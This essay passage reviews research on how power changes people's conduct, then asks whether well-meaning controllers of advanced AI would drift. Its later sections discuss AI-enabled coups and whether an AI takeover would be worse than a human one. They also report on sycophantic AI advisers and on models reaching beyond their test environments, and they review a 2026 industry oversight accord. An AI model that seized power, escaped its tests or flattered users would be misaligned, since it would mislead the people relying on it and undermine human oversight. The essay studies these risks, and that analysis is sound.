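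Guinote and colleagues conclude that power makes people rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. This is usually a habit, so power seems to reveal character, but a cue can make something else come to mind more easily.

A simple model shows how to tell the two ideas apart. Let θ be the pull of someone's disposition and s the pull of the situation, with positive numbers meaning generosity. A and B are the weights that the person gives to each:

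$$\text{generosity} = A\theta + Bs$$

Without power, the weights A and B are both 1. If power amplifies character, only A rises. If power strengthens the response to whatever comes to mind, both rise. In a neutral situation, s is zero, so the two ideas predict the same behaviour.

Suppose a generous person (θ = 2) works in a cut-throat office (s = −4). Without power she scores −2. Power makes her kinder if it raises only A to 1.5, which gives a score of −1, but harsher if it raises both weights to 1.5, which gives −3. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to put people in situations that push them to act against their character, preferably several per person.

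In all three experiments, the responses of people with power depended more on the situation, as Guinote's theory predicts. But the researchers found only that opposing cues cancelled the effect of power, not that powerful people went further than others in the direction of the cue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Being in Power Does Not Always Magnify Personality* obscures this difference by reporting that people with power used the unfamiliar descriptions "instead". The published statistics imply that only about 35 of the 86 students in the token game saw the opposing words. With so few people in four groups, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

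Among students without power in the token game, the selfish ones gave away slightly more than the cooperative ones. This is also puzzling, because one would expect the questionnaire to predict ordinary people's behaviour at least a little. Perhaps hearing that their opinion counted for nothing made these students hide or ignore their own inclinations. The researchers had no comparison group that was told nothing about power, so some of what looks like power amplifying character may be powerlessness suppressing it.

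Other research suggests that powerful people are harder to influence. In a 2008 experiment that Nautilus describes, students drew an alien creature after recalling a time when they had or lacked power. Seeing an example with wings made those who had recalled lacking power more likely to draw wings, but did not affect those who had recalled having it. If power makes people rely on whatever comes to mind, the example should have influenced the powerful group more. *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints* (2012) likewise reports that people with more power and more focus on themselves were less swayed by others when making ethical decisions. Powerful people may respond to cues that suggest a goal but resist ones that feel like pressure to conform, though nobody seems to have tested both in a single experiment.

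### Answering to others

*Acceleration With Steering* reports three experiments on what happens when people have power and also consider others. In the first two, people with power explained their decisions more candidly and respectfully if they also had to account for them or had taken the other person's perspective. In the third, pairs made a decision face to face, with one person in a more powerful role. Combining power with perspective-taking led the pairs to share more of the important information and decide more accurately.

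These results are useful, but a manager can explain an unfair decision politely. If Ruth had to justify each contract to the hospital's board, she might choose better suppliers or just write better justifications. The earlier finding that powerful people are more generous when others can see them would help predict which, but it may depend on a single small experiment.

Accountability also reduces power. A board that can overrule Ruth takes away some of her control over who gets contracts. If she then behaves better, it may be because she has less opportunity to misbehave, and her attitude to the job may not have changed.

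### Responsibility or opportunity

People can see a powerful job mainly as a chance to do what they want or as a duty to those who depend on them. Culture may influence which view comes to mind. In studies that Nautilus summarises, priming people with the idea of power led European Americans to think of entitlement and behave more selfishly, and led Asian Americans to think of responsibility and behave less selfishly.

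In *A matter of focus*, Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (2017) tried to influence how people saw power before giving them any. They asked 76 students to write about something good that had happened either to themselves or to someone they knew. The students then played the organiser of a big sports event and made decisions that affected the athletes, such as whether to require drug tests. Those who had written about someone else felt more responsible for others, averaging 6.99 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.36 among those who had written about themselves (d of about 0.5). The two groups didn't clearly differ in how much opportunity they saw in the role.

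In a second experiment, 85 students imagined being a manager or an assistant. Managers who had first written about someone else again felt more responsible than those who had written about themselves (6.57 against 5.95), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Managers who had written about a healthy diet averaged 6.29, about midway between the two. Thinking about another person may have increased the sense of responsibility, or thinking about oneself may have reduced it. Scholl and colleagues don't regard the diet group as a proper control, because many in it had written about their own eating.

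A third experiment compared paying attention to another person with perspective-taking, or imagining oneself in that person's position. Paying attention did more to make people with power feel responsible. The researchers had suspected this, because people who try to imagine another's view usually start from their own. Perspective-taking did help in *Acceleration With Steering*, but those experiments measured how people explained decisions and shared information.

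Scholl and colleagues measured feelings a few minutes after a writing exercise, and nobody in their experiments had real athletes or staff to look after. Instructions that define the job may work better than a writing exercise. Scholl and colleagues cite research by Overbeck and Park in which people with power were more considerate when told to look after others' well-being than when told to raise performance. An employer can give that instruction every day and pay managers for following it.

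### Control over others or independence from them

*Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* distinguishes influence, which is control over other people, from autonomy, which is control over one's own life. A manager who controls other people's pay has influence, while someone with a large inheritance may have autonomy without influence. The paper cites research in which the two had different effects on aggressiveness and exploitation.

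Its own four studies, with 2,744 participants, measured what people believe about power and morality. In the first, people expected the powerful to behave much less morally than the powerless (d = 0.74), a larger effect than most of those found on actual conduct. Overall, participants associated both influence and autonomy with immorality, but their beliefs aren't evidence that either one corrupts.

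In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues separated two parts of a leader's control in an experiment with 445 business students. Having more followers made leaders' moral reasoning less principled, while having more discretion over payments made them act more in their own interest. Limiting what a manager can take may therefore prevent more theft than giving her a smaller team. But discretion over payments is still control over others, so the experiment doesn't show what independence alone would do.

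### Security, legitimacy and time

Maner and Mead told some student leaders that they could lose their position if they performed badly. According to Nautilus, leaders with a strong desire for dominance, but not those who wanted prestige, then tended to exclude talented members of their group. This protected the leaders' position but hurt the group's performance. *On power and its corrupting effects* cites findings that powerful people who feel incompetent are more aggressive, and that people with power but little respect, such as prison guards, treat others in more demeaning ways.

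The threat of replacement makes leaders accountable, but it also gives a dominant leader a reason to get rid of anyone who might replace him. It would help if institutions gave someone else control over hiring and dismissal and let outsiders judge his performance.

Insecure power seems to make some people behave worse, but illegitimate power may make people more critical of themselves. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* reports that powerful people condemned cheating more than powerless people did, but also cheated more. People whose power was illegitimate judged their own wrongdoing more strictly than other people's. If this is right, a properly appointed manager may excuse herself more readily because she believes she deserves her position. But the legitimacy result is about judgements, and people can judge themselves harshly and still do terrible things. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist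 who fabricated data in many other studies, co-wrote the paper. According to *Notes on the psychology of power*, his co-author Lammers says that the investigating committee cleared this one.

How long someone has had power could matter too, but none of these experiments varied it. Melissa Williams and colleagues came closest by studying people who usually had little power and suddenly gained some. According to Nautilus, power made men more hostile towards women if they felt entitled to it, while a brief boost in power reduced hostility among men who were comfortable with the influence they already had. This suggests that the early days of a job may be the most dangerous for someone who has long resented being powerless. If callousness instead becomes a habit over time, the later years would be worse.

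### Why selection and corruption multiply

If power harms the conduct of only some people, its average effect depends on who gets it, as in the earlier example of corruptible people seeking office. Let q be the share of power holders who are susceptible, and h the number of points by which power increases their misconduct. If power doesn't affect anyone else:

$$\text{average effect of power} = q \times h$$

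Suppose h, the effect of power on each susceptible person, is 6 points. The average effect is then 1.2 points if a fifth of power holders are susceptible, and 3 points if half are. An experiment that randomly assigned power in a population where a fifth of people are susceptible would therefore find less than half the average effect that power has in an institution where half the managers are susceptible.

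The share of susceptible people would rise from a fifth to a half only if they were four times as likely as others to gain power. That is a large advantage for one competition, given how weakly dark traits predict who becomes a leader. If they were 1.5 times as likely, their share would be about 27% and the average effect about 1.6. But if they were 1.6 times as likely as others to succeed in each of three rounds of promotion, their share would reach about half.

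If power also improves some people, as Chen and DeCelles and their colleagues found, selection can determine whether power does harm on average. Suppose power raises misconduct by 6 points in susceptible people and lowers it by 1.5 points in everyone else. If a fifth of holders are susceptible, the average effect is zero (0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1.5). If half are, power raises misconduct by an average of 2.25 points.

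Nobody has shown that susceptible people are more likely to gain power. Narcissists are keener than others to lead, but in the American fraternities and sororities, sympathetic members gained influence. Power's reputation may also affect who wants it. *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* cites evidence that people from lower social classes seek power less because they believe getting it requires immoral behaviour. If honest people stay away for that reason, more positions of power will go to people with fewer scruples.

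Because average harm is the share of susceptible managers multiplied by the harm each one does, combining two reforms achieves less than the sum of their separate effects. In an institution where half the managers are susceptible and the average harm is 3 points, better recruitment that halved their share would cut the average to 1.5. Audits that halved the harm each one does would achieve the same. Doing both would cut it to 0.75, so the second reform would reduce harm by half as much as the first. An institution that can't tell in advance who is susceptible can still get much of the benefit from audits.

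## Would well-meaning controllers of advanced AI drift?

Some well-meaning controllers of advanced AI would probably drift, but no study can show how many. Nobody has ever held that kind of power, and the nearest evidence comes from managers, councillors and students dividing small sums of money. Advanced AI could remove several current restraints on powerful people, but also some of the pressures that make them behave badly.

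Every ruler so far has depended on other people. A dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, and any of them can refuse, stall or resign. If AI systems could do all of this work and did whatever their controller told them, a person or small group could govern without persuading anyone. They might have taken control for good reasons, perhaps to stop someone worse from doing it first. The worry is that their values or conduct would gradually drift from those they started with, and that nobody could stop them. This worry would be unfounded if AI can't replace all those people or won't reliably obey, or if well-meaning people remain so once in power.

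### Who has made this argument?

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, imagine an extreme case in which Hitler or Stalin has AI that obeys him and technology that makes him immortal, so that nobody is left to restrain his sadism. They are mainly concerned with who gains power. They want tests of dark traits that clever people can't cheat, and they would like to screen anyone whose feedback shapes powerful AI systems.

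However, they also accept that power tends to corrupt, and cite Bendahan and colleagues' experiment as evidence. If they are right, someone could honestly pass a test on their first day in power and still be corrupted over the next thirty years.

Althaus and Baumann also list autocrats who enacted relatively beneficial policies, including Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew. Lee was prime minister of Singapore for 31 years, so long rule doesn't always produce a tyrant. But Althaus and Baumann chose these examples to show that a leader's personality matters, so the list can't show how often well-meaning rulers stay well-meaning. All of these rulers also needed other people's cooperation.

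*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. But people could also end up with unchecked power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken controls such as voting and consumer choice. A well-meaning company head might then find that fewer people could refuse him each year, even though he had never tried to seize power.

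Dai suggests in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that AI could corrupt people's values by doing what they want. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and Dai sees no reason to think human values are different. An AI that faithfully serves people could give them so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development can't keep up. For example, a ruler might have to decide whether people may make thousands of copies of their minds. He could get this badly wrong without becoming any more selfish, so screening for dark traits wouldn't help.

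### Is a human ruler at least better than an uncontrolled AI?

Someone could accept the risk of drift and still prefer a human ruler to an AI that nobody controls. Davidson (2025) compares the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He thinks today's AI systems are kinder and more honest than most people, because developers reward them for it. But we should compare the people and the AI systems that would actually seize power. We know roughly how much human values vary, while the values of future AI systems are much harder to predict, so the worst AI systems could be far worse than the worst people.

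To see how this could reverse the ranking, suppose the quality of values follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and only those below a threshold c would seize power. Those who seize it then average:

$$\mu - \sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. In an invented example, people's values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI systems' values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and the threshold is −1. People who seize power then average −1.5 and AI systems that seize it average −2.8, even though AI systems have better values on average.

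Davidson doubts that a single threshold is the right way to think about it. Whether an AI system seizes power may depend less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects rules and other people's control, so a system could break the rules and still want what most people would consider good. But people who seize power are likely to have dark traits, and some people are sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in AI. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. But he warns that developers may train future systems mostly to complete tasks, with less emphasis on kindness, and that such systems might waste much of the future.

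Others disagree. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader recalls that several people on the forum had considered the question and concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation. Neither side has data on either kind of takeover. Some human rulers would surely be better than some AI systems, but that doesn't mean a well-meaning person should take control.

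One reason is that power could remain spread among many people, with neither a human nor an AI taking over. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would mostly reduce the chance of this outcome. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup would give them a chance to take over. Someone who takes power to prevent an AI takeover might therefore make one more likely.

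### What would a controller no longer need?

Suppose the hospital replaces Ruth's buyers with AI systems that follow her orders. She used to listen to one buyer because only he understood the contracts database, but she no longer needs him. None of the systems will resign over the torn gloves. If people pay less attention to those they don't need, as the social distance theory proposes, a ruler who needed nobody would pay very little attention to anyone.

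Kindness would also bring fewer practical benefits. Poor relationships seemed to hold back the selfish, combative people in Anderson and colleagues' study, but they wouldn't hold back a controller whose staff were machines. This matters most for someone who was decent partly to keep allies, and he may not know that about himself.

Ordinary institutions can also dismiss people who get worse. A company that fires a bullying manager limits the harm he can do, even though it doesn't change his character. If nobody could remove the controller of an AI-run state, he could keep doing harm for as long as he lived. He would also have less need to justify himself, and the experiments on accountability provide tentative evidence that people with power explain their decisions more candidly when they have to account for them.

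A controller could also hold power for much longer than anyone researchers have studied. The longest promotion study covered about twenty years, whereas a ruler no one can remove could easily stay in power for fifty, or far longer if medicine improves. If callousness slowly becomes a habit, such a ruler would have plenty of time to develop it.

### Advisers that agree with you

AI advisers could flatter a ruler even if they didn't fear him. AI systems tend to agree with users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading AI models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

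Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more candid one. The flattering chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as commercial systems do. After eight exchanges, people rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. Those who had used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26) and 0.49 points less willing to make amends (0.22 to 0.75).

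Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined disputes and found larger effects. In one, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no clear difference to the results, so a ruler who remembers that his adviser is a machine may not be any safer. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also reports that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. People with power may already hear too little about how others see things, and such an adviser would make that worse.

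These experiments compared flattering advice with candid advice, so they don't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than no chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included a group that got no advice. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with a chatbot.

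The chatbot was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it drew people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

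When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more flattering, it stopped narrowing the gap but didn't clearly widen it. Flattery therefore seems to push people towards what they already think, while the useful information in ordinary AI advice pushes harder the other way. This is consistent with what Cheng and colleagues found. The two studies also used different tasks, and people deciding how to invest money have less to defend than people who may have wronged a friend. A ruler would ask for both kinds of advice and would probably be most vulnerable to flattery when asking whether he had been unfair.

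In both studies, AI made people surer of themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann found that it raised people's confidence in having made the best decision by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. Accuracy also rose where there was a correct answer, so some of that confidence was justified. But a ruler can't easily tell good advice from flattery when there is no correct answer to check it against.

The evidence is mixed on whether a ruler would choose a candid adviser. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra flattery made people enjoy their chatbot less and find it less useful. People may like some flattery but be put off by a lot of it, in which case a ruler might reject an obvious flatterer and keep a subtle one.

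There is some theoretical support for worrying about subtle flattery over long periods. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user, who can still become more and more certain of something false. This happens much less often to users who know the chatbot may be flattering them, but it still happens to some. They quickly notice heavy flattery and become sceptical. Real people may be more gullible than these simulated users, or may lose interest.

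Experiments with real people have been short. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gave 557 people a puzzle with a hidden rule to discover, and the typical participant finished in 5.4 minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this research as evidence that AI may strengthen people's tendency to seek confirmation of their existing beliefs. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less flattering chatbot corrected more of novices' mistaken beliefs than a more flattering one did. Neither study followed people for years or gave them power over anyone.

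### Could secure power make people behave better?

A controller of advanced AI would have less to fear than past dictators did. Davidson points out that people often behave badly as a means to something else, and a world leader with amazing technology and material abundance has less reason to. Such a leader might even behave better once his power was secure. The insecure leaders in Maner and Mead's experiment tended to get rid of rivals, but a ruler whom nobody could replace wouldn't need to.

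But some things stay scarce however rich the world becomes. Only one person can be the most admired, and a narcissist may want that more than money. Abundance also wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted revenge.

Bendahan and colleagues' experiment supports both the prediction that well-meaning controllers of advanced AI would drift and the prediction that they wouldn't. Leaders in the experiment became more selfish mainly when there was much more money to take, which is alarming if control of advanced AI would give someone more to take than anything else could. But a ruler who already has everything he wants gains nothing by taking more. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger, because every leader in it still had a use for the money.

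A controller could also get better advice than any past ruler. He could ask one copy of an AI system to defend a plan and another to attack it. He could test for flattery by describing the same dispute twice, once from each side, and checking whether the system agreed with him both times. A king can't easily do this with his courtiers, who remember which side he is on. But such tests only help a ruler who wants to know whether he is wrong, and one who has begun to drift may stop running them.

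A well-meaning controller's best safeguard might be to bind himself early. On his first day, he could instruct the AI systems to refuse certain orders, even from him, such as an order to cancel an election or imprison a critic. That won't protect anyone if his character changes and he can withdraw the instruction. But a permanent instruction would also lock in his early mistakes, and what looks like drift in someone's values can be learning. A well-meaning king in 1700 who permanently bound his kingdom to his own moral views might have preserved slavery.

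A compromise would allow changes only after a long delay and with the agreement of an elected assembly. This would make the ruler depend on other people again. But he would have to give up power while he still feels sure of his own goodness and sees little need to. If the evolutionary argument is right, his confidence would be sincere but would not predict how he would behave later.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

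Suppose a well-meaning controller has a 1% chance each year of drifting in a lasting and harmful way. If h is the yearly risk and n the number of years, the chance that he drifts at some point is:

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

With h at 0.01, the chance is about 26% over 30 years and 63% over 100. The 1% is invented, and the result depends heavily on whether the risk stays the same and whether people can recover:

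| Assumption | Chance that he has drifted and not recovered after 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 26% | 63% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its value each year | 9% | 10% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year | 53% | Over 99% |
| 1% every year, with a 10% yearly chance of recovery | 9% | 9% |

The yearly risk of drift might fall over time if the early days are the most dangerous, or if people who haven't drifted after ten years are the kind who never will. It might rise if habits harden or honest critics gradually disappear. If the risk falls quickly enough, even an extremely long reign adds little danger, but if it stays constant or rises, a ruler who never leaves will almost certainly drift eventually.

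The possibility of recovery reduces the risk less than the last row suggests. The chance that the ruler drifts at some point in 30 years is still 26%, and with a 10% yearly chance of recovery, an episode of drift lasts about ten years on average. If he starts a war or permanently changes the constitution during that time, his recovery won't undo it.

Sharing power could reduce the risk or increase it. Suppose five people each have an independent 1% yearly risk of lasting drift. If any one of them can misuse the AI systems alone, the chance that at least one drifts within 30 years is about 78%. If misuse takes three of them, the chance that at least three drift in that time is about 11%. But five people who rely on the same flattering adviser, or who praise each other, may well drift together, in which case requiring three to agree would offer much less protection.

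We can't tell from existing studies whether the yearly risk of drift is closer to 1% or 0.1%. A 0.1% yearly risk would add up to only 3% over 30 years. The panel studies of promotion could easily miss even a 1% yearly risk, because large changes in a few managers barely move the average. Even a precise figure for managers might be badly wrong for someone who controlled an army of machines.

### Who checks the people in charge of AI companies?

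On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

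The accord commits each company to four layers of oversight. The table shows what each layer covers and, in the last column, how it might catch drift in the people in charge, which is an inference and not part of the accord:

| Layer | What it covers | What it would need to catch drift in controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Models' capabilities and alignment, including hacking and biological or chemical threats | Records of what executives tell the models to do |
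| Internal team | Whether those controls work and problems get fixed | Protection from the executives it would be checking |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Whether those controls work | Access to executives' instructions and freedom to publish |
| Independent board committee | Reports from the other layers, and whether problems get fixed | Power to restrain or dismiss the chief executive |

All four layers are mainly about the systems, which is understandable because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. But according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord's stated aim is public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended". If a chief executive's intentions have changed for the worse, a system that works as he intends will carry them out. It could pass every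 technical test while helping him spy on his critics.

The board committee is the closest thing to a check on the controllers, because it is supposed to be independent and to make sure problems get fixed. Whether it could stop a chief executive depends on who appoints its members and whether they can overrule him. The outside auditor may also be a weaker check than it sounds. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company that picks its own auditor can avoid those who ask awkward questions about its leaders.

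The executives' public statements about the accord also focus on the technology. Under the text they signed, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which leaves the people who run each company to check themselves. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump described a race with one winner and probably no second place. If he is right, the winner may have no rival strong enough to restrain them.

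The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these commitments into law. A law aimed at drift in the controllers would need to add different provisions, such as two-person approval of any dangerous instruction and records that executives can't delete. It could also require AI systems to refuse to help anyone, including their owners, evade elections or courts. For now, the leaders of AI companies depend on engineers who can resign and customers who can leave, which gives outsiders some influence over them. That influence will shrink if AI takes over more of the work.
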